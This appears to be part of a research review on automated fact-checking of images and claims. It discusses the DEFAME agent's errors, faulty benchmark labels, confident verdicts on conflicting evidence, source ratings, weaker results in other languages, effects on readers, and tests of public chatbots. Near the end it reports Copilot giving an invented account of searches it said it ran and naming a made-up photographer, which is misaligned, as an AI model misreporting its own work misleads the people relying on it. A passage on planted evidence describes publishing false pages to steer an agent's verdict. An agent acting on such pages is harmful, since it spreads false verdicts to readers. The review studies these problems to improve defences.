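Confusing similar labels is the least harmful of these errors. An agent that traces the Toronto police photograph to 2010 has shown that the claim about 2022 is false, but if it answers "misleading" and the fact-checkers chose "refuted", its answer is marked wrong, just as if it had called the claim true. DEFAME's 69.7% accuracy on ClaimReview2024+ therefore understates how often it would give a useful warning.

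DEFAME failed to check the picture of fish on power lines because it could not get the evidence. The source was a video on a website that DEFAME could not read, and the planning stage kept proposing almost the same search. Braun and colleagues report that restricted websites and evidence inside videos often cause this kind of failure.

Pavlíček and colleagues describe a case in which their text-only system gave a verdict that contradicted its own reasoning. The claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring what workers have contributed to the country. The system found a sentence stating that the holiday does honour these contributions, and the model correctly reasoned that the claim was refuted, but it entered "supported" as its verdict. If the model filled in its answer in the order the paper lists, it chose the verdict before it wrote the reasoning. DEFAME's judging prompt asks for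 the reasons first, which should make this error less likely.

DEFAME judged the picture of the officers' spouses' luncheon too early, but the mistake seems to have begun before the judging stage. In its summary of the news article, DEFAME wrote that "the photo in question" was taken at the luncheon, although the article was about a different photograph. It then relied on this summary in its analysis and verdict.

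### Wrong and outdated reference answers

Braun and colleagues examined 20 of DEFAME's errors on VERITE and concluded that the reference label was wrong for three of them. One of these involved a photograph of Clarence Thomas and his wife, which VERITE labels as correctly dated to September 2018. But an article from 6 September 2018 reported that a woman in the picture had shared it on Instagram in July.

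The other two concern a photograph of a crowd. One caption places it at the "Area 51 Raid", a September 2019 gathering near an American military base, and the other at a religious event in South Africa in 2014. VERITE labels the South African caption as true. DEFAME's reverse image search found CBS News and other outlets using the photograph in reports on the Area 51 gathering, so the two labels are evidently switched.

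If wrong labels caused three in 20 of all DEFAME's errors on VERITE, correcting the labels would raise its accuracy from 83.9% to about 86%. With such a small sample, the gain could be anywhere from one to six points. The net gain could also be smaller, because DEFAME may have received credit for wrong answers that matched wrong labels.

Some of MOCHEG's reference answers were once correct but no longer are. The chicken nugget claim is one example. Braun and colleagues also list claims that Al Gore's house uses far more energy than the average American home, that Oreo has a new Lady Gaga cookie, and that Anthony Fauci will make millions from a new book. The right verdict on each depends on the date, so an agent can lose points for a correct verdict based on recent evidence. The researchers recommend adding dates to claims and reference answers, updating the answers regularly, or leaving such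 claims out.

### Why agents rarely leave a claim undecided

Outdated answers only partly explain DEFAME's overconfidence on MOCHEG. DEFAME's stopping rule also favours definite verdicts, but models tend to give them even without such a rule. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports that no system in the second AVeriTeC competition scored above 0.1 on claims with insufficient or conflicting evidence. The leading systems on AVerImaTeC had similar trouble.

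Poor searching could explain such results, so *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) tested models without search. The models received 285 AVeriTeC claims with the annotators' evidence and chose among four labels. The correct label for 150 of the claims was "conflicting". One of these 150 claims was that face masks cause hypoxia (a lack of oxygen). The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for a long time. A panel of three models labelled the claim "refuted", with an average confidence of 0.96.

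Four newer models, tested one at a time, labeled between 21.3% (Mistral Small 4) and 48.0% (gpt-oss-120b) of the conflicting claims as "supported" or "refuted". GPT-5.6 Terra did so for 29.3%. The prompt explained in detail when to answer "conflicting" and gave three examples. When the prompt only named the four labels, the rates rose to between 59.3% and 64.4%.

In a separate test, Xu asked the models whether the evidence conflicted. Two models gave answers reliable enough to analyse, and they recognised the conflict in about two thirds of the claims on which they had wrongly picked a side. They may have picked a side anyway because training rewards a confident guess more than an admission of uncertainty, an explanation Xu mentions but did not test.

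More searching cannot fix this kind of error, because the model already has evidence on both sides. Searching can help when evidence is missing, but the model must still report when the evidence is insufficient. The three-model panel gave a verdict for or against 6 of the 35 claims that had insufficient evidence.

Xu measured these rates with the newer models' reasoning turned off or minimised where possible, so those models may do better in normal use. The "conflicting" labels are also uncertain, because the AVeriTeC paper does not report how well annotators agreed on that label, and Xu started an independent check but did not finish it.

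Rules that make a system more cautious can also make it withhold correct verdicts. In the system that Pavlíček and colleagues tested, a program replaced a definite verdict with "not enough information" unless the model had marked at least one passage as clear evidence for that verdict. When the system searched small collections, it gave this label to 34 claims that were actually supported or refuted. The model had received all the annotated evidence for 33 of them. Of those 33, the model had given no definite verdict on 15, and the program had overturned its verdict on the other 18. Without the program's rules, accuracy on AVeriTeC would have been 71% instead of 65%.

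Xu got a similar result with a second model that looked for mixed evidence on each part of a claim. When this model's findings alone determined the label, accuracy on claims with one-sided evidence fell from 78% to 39%. A developer therefore has to decide which mistake is worse. For a newsroom, an unnecessary "not enough information" creates some extra work, but a confident wrong verdict could be published.

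### When text overrides the image

A model can also make mistakes because it gives more weight to the text next to a picture than to the picture itself. *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (Lai and Huang, 2026) tested this in April and May 2026 with 998 images, half ordinary photographs and half AI-generated scenes that defy common sense. Each image came with a question and a sentence that was true, false or irrelevant.

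For the strange scenes, the false sentence supported the answer that common sense would suggest. In an invented example of the same kind, a picture shows a driver filling a car with milk, the question asks what the driver is pouring, and the sentence says that it is petrol. The table gives the accuracy of six models on the 499 strange scenes:

| Model | Image only | Image with false text | Stronger instruction to trust the image | Two steps, text visible throughout | Two steps, text hidden at first |
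|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 26.3% | 7.9% | 50.5% | 63.7% | **84.2%** |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.3% | 66.7% | 80.8% | 81.8% | **86.4%** |
| Qwen3-VL Thinking | 35.7% | 41.7% | 62.3% | 75.6% | **80.0%** |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6% | 52.3% | 71.3% | 71.7% | **79.9%** |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 36.1% | 49.3% | **68.3%** | 64.0% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-VL Instruct | 56.2% | **77.8%** | 76.0% | 64.5% | 68.0% |

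With the false text, GPT-5.1 was right only 7.9% of the time, and 92.0% of its answers agreed with the text, even though the prompt told it to prioritize the image. A stronger instruction helped five of the six models, but GPT-5.1 was still wrong about half the time.

The last two columns show a more elaborate remedy, in which the model first describes what it sees and a second call compares that description with the text. Hiding the text during the first step gave the best results for four models, but for Kimi-K2.5 it was worse than leaving the text visible. Much of the benefit came from the second call. When Lai and Huang scored GPT-5.1's first description as its answer, accuracy was only 49.7%.

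Five models did better with false text than with no text, and GPT-5.1 is the only clear case in which false text made a model worse. The "image only" prompt did not tell the models to prioritize the image, so the two columns differ in more than the text. A false sentence may also help by drawing attention to the right part of the picture.

GPT-5.1's sharp drop in score also depended on the wording of the false sentences, which Gemini 3 Flash had written. When GPT-4o rewrote them for 100 of the images, GPT-5.1 scored 68.0% with the image and text together and 85.0% with the two-step method. The three other models in that test scored higher with the image and text together. Lai and Huang recommend testing each model on a small sample before choosing a method.

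Fact-checking agents are exposed to this problem because they usually give the model the picture together with the claim and text from web pages. Describing the picture first could help an agent notice that a caption doesn't match, but it would not help much with the Lahore photograph, because that picture is consistent with its false caption. An agent also shouldn't always trust the image over the text, since an accurate article may be the only thing that contradicts an edited picture, as in the Weidel case.

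### Unreliable and planted sources

DEFAME doesn't rate its sources. Braun and colleagues say it relies on several sources and on the search engine to rank trustworthy pages highly, but they acknowledge that it can still use unreliable pages.

One of DEFAME's published reports shows that it can accept a claim on weak evidence. The claim, accompanied by a photograph, was that bars in Istanbul in the 1960s employed men to carry drunk customers home in baskets. DEFAME found a similar picture on a site called Paintvine and a page called "Paintvine History in Memes", and its summary described that page as "confirming" that the practice existed. GeoCLIP gave a 26% probability that the photograph was from Turkey, only slightly higher than the 22% for Albania. DEFAME answered "supported", which matched the reference label, but a human checker would be unlikely to accept a meme page as confirmation.

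#### Whether ratings help

In *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested whether information about sources helps when web pages disagree. They searched Google for 3,180 text claims and kept 611 for which GPT-4 found both pages supporting the claim and pages opposing it. For example, the BBC and the Iranian Mehr News Agency took opposite positions on the claim that the footballer Paul Pogba had left the French national team over remarks by President Macron.

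They took ratings of each source from the website Media Bias/Fact Check and used them in three ways:

| Accuracy | Llama 3.1 | Qwen2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ratings | 71.4% | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| Program removes low-rated sources | 71.5% | 78.4% | 77.7% |
| Program ranks passages partly by rating | 67.8% | 75.6% | 75.1% |
| Model reads the rating beside each passage | **73.2%** | **79.2%** | **79.9%** |

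Removing low-rated sources made almost no difference, and using the ratings to rank passages made results worse. Ge and colleagues explain that a reputable source may contain little about a particular claim, while a poor one may contain the misleading statement the model needs in order to refute it. Giving the model the ratings worked better because it could weigh them against the content.

But the gains were small. Ge and colleagues describe a ten-point improvement in F1 for Llama 3.1, but their results show a gain of only two to three points with the same direct prompt. Since 486 of the 611 claims are false, always answering "no" would have been right 79.5% of the time, about as often as the best system in the table. The models were small open ones from 2024, and newer ones may make better use of the ratings.

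People find this difficult too. The annotators in the same study trusted 69.8% of the misleading sources that Media Bias/Fact Check had flagged as unreliable.

Some websites also have no ratings. A media background check fills this gap with a short description of a source's ownership, political leaning, editorial practices and record of accuracy. *MEDIAREF* (2026) presents a public collection of material for such checks. Xu and colleagues' AgentFact instead has a model rate each website during the fact-check. Ge and colleagues found no clear benefit from adding automatically written descriptions to the expert ratings, so a model's assessment of a source may be less reliable than an expert's.

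#### Evidence planted to deceive

People can also mislead an agent by publishing false evidence for it to find. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026), a survey of the research, concludes that such evidence can lead a fact-checking agent to a wrong verdict even when nobody has altered the claim or the model.

Schlichtkrull (2025), in *Attacks by Content*, points out that the usual defences look for hidden instructions to the model, so they miss pages that contain only false information. He proposes that agents fact-check what they retrieve by looking for other evidence about the same claim and assessing whether the source is trustworthy.

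Confirmation from other pages is useful only if those pages are independent. Several websites had reported the story of the 101-year-old mother, for example, but all were repeating the same hoax. An agent would therefore need to find out where each page got its information, and DEFAME has no step for this.

### Languages other than English

Most of the tests described so far use English claims, and results in other languages can be much worse, at least for small models. In *ORBIT*, Trieu, Nguyen-Tran and colleagues (2026) translated the 2,442 MOCHEG test claims and their text evidence into eight languages with Google's translation service, but kept the same images. The model, Qwen3-VL 4B, received the evidence and did not have to search for it. With everything in English, its accuracy was 55.0%.

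| Language | Only the evidence translated | Only the claim translated |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 53.6% | 54.6% |
| Russian | 53.0% | 54.0% |
| Japanese | 51.8% | 54.5% |
| Vietnamese | 51.7% | 54.1% |
| Javanese | 47.7% | 48.3% |
| Welsh | 43.2% | 46.4% |
| Māori | 38.7% | 42.8% |
| Tigrinya | 37.0% | 40.1% |

Accuracy changed little with the first four languages but fell sharply with the other four, which have far less text available for training. With evidence in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia, the model did only slightly better than random guessing among three verdicts.

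Translating only the claim hurt performance nearly as much as translating the evidence, although Trieu and colleagues call the language of the evidence the dominant cause of the drop. They also attribute the drop partly to a failure to connect the text with the image. A simpler explanation is that the model can barely process text in these languages. Poor translations may also have contributed.

Their remedy, ORBIT, needs no further training. It measures the average difference between the model's internal representations of the same text in English and in the other language, then adds this difference when the model reads a new claim. They report that it recovers much of the lost accuracy and works better than translating the text back. They also describe large commercial models as more robust across languages, but for this they cite the developers' own reports on other tests.

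Scores in less studied languages can also be misleadingly high. *NEPOOC-M* (Khatiwada, 2026) contains 545 images from Nepal, each with a true and a false caption, mostly in Nepali. A classifier given only the captions reached a macro-F1 of 0.95. The true and false captions differed in length and final punctuation. Removing all punctuation and retraining the classifiers lowered their scores by about 21 points.

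Neither study tests an agent that searches the web, where language creates a further difficulty. One false claim in Nepal used photographs of Delhi as proof of new infrastructure in Madhesh Province. The evidence against such a claim may exist only in local reports. DEFAME's prompt includes an instruction to use relevant information from pages in other languages, but no instruction to search in those languages.

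## Do their reports help the people who read them?

Researchers have tested how agents' reports affect readers, which accuracy scores don't measure. They have looked at whether readers find the reports well justified, whether the reports help readers tell true claims from false ones, and whether readers later judge new claims better without help. The results so far are quite different for each question.

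### Whether a report looks well justified

Braun and colleagues asked people to rate fact-checking reports on 36 claims from VERITE, MOCHEG and AVeriTeC. Some reports came from DEFAME and others from GPT-4o, which reasoned step by step but could not search. The researchers gave both kinds the same layout to disguise their origin. Raters scored each report from 1 to 5 on two qualities:

- **Coherence:** the report is logical, with no contradictions or gaps.
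- **Completeness:** the evidence in the report is enough to derive the verdict.

DEFAME's reports scored significantly higher than GPT-4o's for completeness, but there was no significant difference in coherence. The difference in completeness isn't surprising, because GPT-4o had no sources to present. Of the 185 ratings, 154 were of DEFAME's reports and only 31 were of GPT-4o's, less than one per claim. All the raters had a higher education, so other readers might respond differently.

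A complete report can still be wrong. DEFAME's report on the officers' spouses' luncheon cites a news article and says that a viral tweet had mistakenly placed the photograph at the White House, but the article is about a different photograph. A reader who didn't open the article would have little reason to suspect this.

Braun and colleagues also compared DEFAME's justifications for MOCHEG claims with those of professional fact-checkers, using ROUGE-L, a measure of shared word sequences. Showing the model a single example raised DEFAME's score from 18.7 to 25.4, slightly above a system trained on the fact-checkers' texts (24.8). Braun and colleagues conclude that the measure is sensitive to wording and that the higher score doesn't mean the explanations were much better.

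### Whether readers become more accurate

An early test with readers used SNIFFER, a detector of out-of-context images. To build it, Qi, Yan and colleagues (2024) trained InstructBLIP, an open multimodal model, in two stages. They first taught the model to name the people and places in news photographs, because it tended to describe a politician as just "a man". They then trained it on mismatched pictures and captions, along with GPT-4's explanations of what was wrong.

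SNIFFER compares a picture with its caption, then compares the caption with text from web pages that carry the picture. A language model combines the two findings. For example, one caption named the British politician Nick Clegg and two colleagues, but SNIFFER recognised the tennis player Tim Henman in the picture, and the web pages were about another tennis player's funeral. In Qi and colleagues' own test on NewsCLIPpings, SNIFFER was right 88.4% of the time.

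Ten people judged 20 pictures with false captions before and after reading SNIFFER's verdicts and explanations. They called 69% of the pictures fake at first, and after reading, they changed their minds in 87% of the cases they had got wrong. Because the test included no true captions, it could not show whether SNIFFER would also persuade people to reject them.

*Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, which compared ways of presenting a correction. The researchers recruited people in the United States, India and Singapore between October 2024 and February 2025. They give the sample as about 2,200, but according to their detailed figures, that is the size of each comparison between two groups, and more than 4,000 people took part in all.

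The false items were real photographs with false captions. One showed an Amish parade in support of Donald Trump in Ohio in 2020, with the claim that over 200,000 Amish people had registered to vote for him in Pennsylvania in 2024. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four groups:

- The control group saw unrelated news and no correction.
- The links group received links to the sources.
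- The explanation group read a written fact-check.
- The chatbot group discussed the item with a chatbot, which asked what they saw in the picture and how the original caption compared with the claim, then summarised the findings.

The chatbot ran on a general model, Llama 3.1 70B, and took only its sequence of checks from SNIFFER, although Jaidka and colleagues describe it as built on SNIFFER. It also received the original caption, so it didn't have to find out where the picture came from. The experiment therefore tested a way of explaining evidence, and SNIFFER's accuracy as a detector had little effect on the result.

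Participants rated from 1 to 5 how truthful and how fake each item seemed. The researchers combined the two ratings into a discernment score, which for a false item is

discernment = [(6 − truthful rating) + fake rating] / 2

For true items, the two ratings swap places. Participants also rated how willing they were to share the false items. These are the averages immediately after the corrections:

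| Group | Discernment (higher is better) | Willingness to share false items (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 3.21 | 2.70 |
| Links | 3.22 | 2.54 |
| Written explanation | 3.23 | 2.56 |
| Chatbot | **3.27** | **2.54** |

Only the chatbot improved discernment significantly, but by just 0.06 points on a five-point scale. Its lead over the written explanation was about half that and could be due to chance. All three corrections reduced willingness to share by about 0.15 points, so links were as effective as a conversation. The reduction came from India and Singapore. In the United States, where the study took place just before the 2024 presidential election, none of the corrections had a significant effect on sharing.

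### Whether readers learn to judge later claims

About half the participants returned a week later and judged more items, at first without help. Relative to the control group, the chatbot group's discernment had fallen by 0.10 points, while the other two groups' had barely changed. If the chatbot group began the week 0.06 points ahead of the control group, it would have ended about 0.04 points behind, which is practically level.

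Jaidka and colleagues interpret the fall as a real decline specific to the chatbot. The evidence for this is weak, because the fall could be due to chance (p = 0.09). Their strongest result is from India, where the chatbot group's ratings fell by 0.53 points relative to the control group's. But that figure compares the later ratings with those for only the last false item each person saw in the first session. When all the items from the first session are included, the fall is 0.16 points and no longer statistically significant. It is safer to conclude that one conversation brought no lasting benefit.

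In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), 67 people from the United States and Britain took part in three sessions over four weeks, judging whether news pictures with headlines were real or AI-generated. In each session they judged four items alone, discussed them with GPT-4o, which could search the web, and judged them again. They then judged new items without help.

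Talking to the chatbot raised people's accuracy by an average of 21.3 percentage points. But their accuracy on the new items at the end of each session was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in the first session. Almost all the decline came from people accepting fake items as real.

Rani and colleagues warn that relying on AI may weaken people's ability to detect misinformation. But accuracy at the start of the sessions fell by only 6.8 points over the same period, which could be due to chance. If people had lost a skill, the loss should have been just as visible at the start. Rani and colleagues acknowledge that tiredness after the conversations may explain part of the larger drop. A comparison group that did the same sessions without a chatbot would have helped to separate tiredness from loss of skill.

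### What happens when the system is wrong

Neither experiment tested the effect of a wrong verdict. Jaidka and colleagues gave their chatbot the original captions, and Rani and colleagues removed the six items, out of 55, that GPT-4o had misjudged. The results therefore apply to a chatbot that is nearly always right, but the agents in published tests often make mistakes.

In Rani and colleagues' study, people who started with the wrong answer changed it in 81% of conversations. A chatbot that argued as persuasively for a false claim might mislead many users, although people whose first answer is right may be harder to sway.

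*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) examined how wrong verdicts from an AI assistant affect people who use it to check facts. The study covered text, not images, and the results given here are for cases in which the model was relatively unsure. Showing people only the evidence and search results raised their accuracy from 61.5% to 79.3% when the assistant's judgement was correct, and did not lower it when the judgement was wrong. Some other displays helped the most when the assistant was right but did the most harm when it was wrong, so they did not improve accuracy overall.

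This is a reason to put a report's sources before its verdict. For a photograph, the reader could see an older copy of it, with its caption and date, and draw a conclusion before reading the agent's. Jaidka and colleagues recommend something similar, but they did not test it.

### Public chatbots asked to verify images

The public is more likely to ask a general chatbot about a picture than to run an agent like DEFAME. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, people asked Grok, the chatbot built into X, whether images of the fighting were real. NPR (2025) reported that Grok contradicted itself, even though it drew on corrections by X users.

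For *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2025), Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested seven chatbots on ten photographs by professional photojournalists. The chatbots were two versions of ChatGPT (o4-mini-high and GPT-5), Perplexity, Grok, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. The researchers asked whether each picture was real, where and when it was taken, and who took it.

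Only 14 answers to the 280 queries gave the correct place, date and photographer. GPT-5 did best, identifying all three just over a quarter of the time. This is a strict standard, since a checker can often expose a false caption without knowing the photographer's name. But every chatbot called at least one of the ten real photographs AI-generated, and o4-mini-high did so for six. GPT-5 rejected a Reuters photograph from Gaza because it had not found the picture in the news.

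The chatbots' main weakness was that they usually searched for a description of the picture in words, which can fit many pictures. One version of ChatGPT confused a kitchen damaged by an earthquake in Morocco with one shelled in Ukraine, because both had a partly collapsed ceiling. Grok mistook a flood in Valencia for one in Venice after reading "Venice Beach" on someone's shirt. GPT-5 seemed to run a real reverse image search, but only sometimes.

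#### Tests in 2026

Full Fact began a trial in February 2026 that comes closer to everyday use. Its reporters put a neutral question about each claim to ChatGPT 5, Grok 4 and three Gemini models (2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro) just before publishing a fact-check, when the chatbots could not yet copy Full Fact's answer. They asked again after publication.

In the trial's first five months, Full Fact recorded 39 major errors, some shared by several models. In its published list, 32 of the 39 concern pictures or videos. ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted a fake picture of a broken aircraft window as real, while Gemini 3.1 Pro called genuine footage of a 2020 market fire AI-generated. Full Fact doesn't give the total number of questions, so the trial shows what kinds of mistakes occur but not how often.

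OpenAI and Google both objected that Full Fact had used their interfaces for developers instead of the ordinary apps. OpenAI added that the questions contained links to social media posts, not the image or video files, so some errors may have occurred because a model did not receive the picture. Google said the Gemini models tested were out of date and that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when Google repeated the test. Full Fact's articles were probably online by then, so Gemini could have drawn on them.

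This matters because the articles often changed the chatbots' answers. All the models that had accepted the aircraft picture corrected themselves after Full Fact published its check, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro continued to describe a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission as real. Chatbots may therefore be least reliable when a picture is new and most useful after a human has checked it.

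A chatbot can fail to recognize a picture made with the same company's AI. AFP (2025) found that Gemini and Copilot both identified a picture of a protest as genuine, although someone had generated it with Gemini.

Chatbots may do better with other kinds of claims. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, tested chatbots on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia (Huo, 2026, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*). The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse.

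#### How these chatbots differ from purpose-built agents

Unlike most of these chatbots, DEFAME can search with the picture itself, and its report lists the searches that its program ran. A chatbot's own account of what it did may be false. When asked about a photograph of an earthquake in Myanmar, Copilot replied that it had used three reverse image search engines and US copyright records, and that "John Smith" had taken the picture in Moscow. A reader who didn't check such an answer could think it was complete.

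None of these tests ran DEFAME or a similar agent on the same pictures, so they don't measure how much more accurate a purpose-built agent would be.

### Use by professional fact-checkers

Professionals can use a chatbot's suggestions without accepting its verdict. Foeke Postma, a researcher at Bellingcat, told CJR that he uses chatbots as "a very specific tool" for noticing details such as signs, plants and building styles. This is most useful for a new picture that a reverse image search can't find. Mike Caulfield, who studies online information, called the chatbots' reasoning "just a first draft" that is valuable because it provides a clue to verify. These two experts' experiences don't show how much time or accuracy a newsroom would gain.

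Another approach is to give professionals tools and let them judge the claim. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) presents the Verification Assistant, which its developers designed with a panel of journalists and fact-checkers. The user submits a web address and sees the results of several text and media analyses on one page. The program does not reduce them to "real" or "fake". The developers note that most research tools never reach journalists in a usable form because they require technical expertise.

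Braun and colleagues also see DEFAME as a possible assistant for human fact-checkers. They say its output is below professional quality and its results are not yet good enough for real-world use. The experiments with readers support keeping a human in charge, but they tested members of the public, not professional fact-checkers. A professional who routinely opens the sources might catch an error like the one in the luncheon report, or might lose time checking a summary when a direct search would have been enough.
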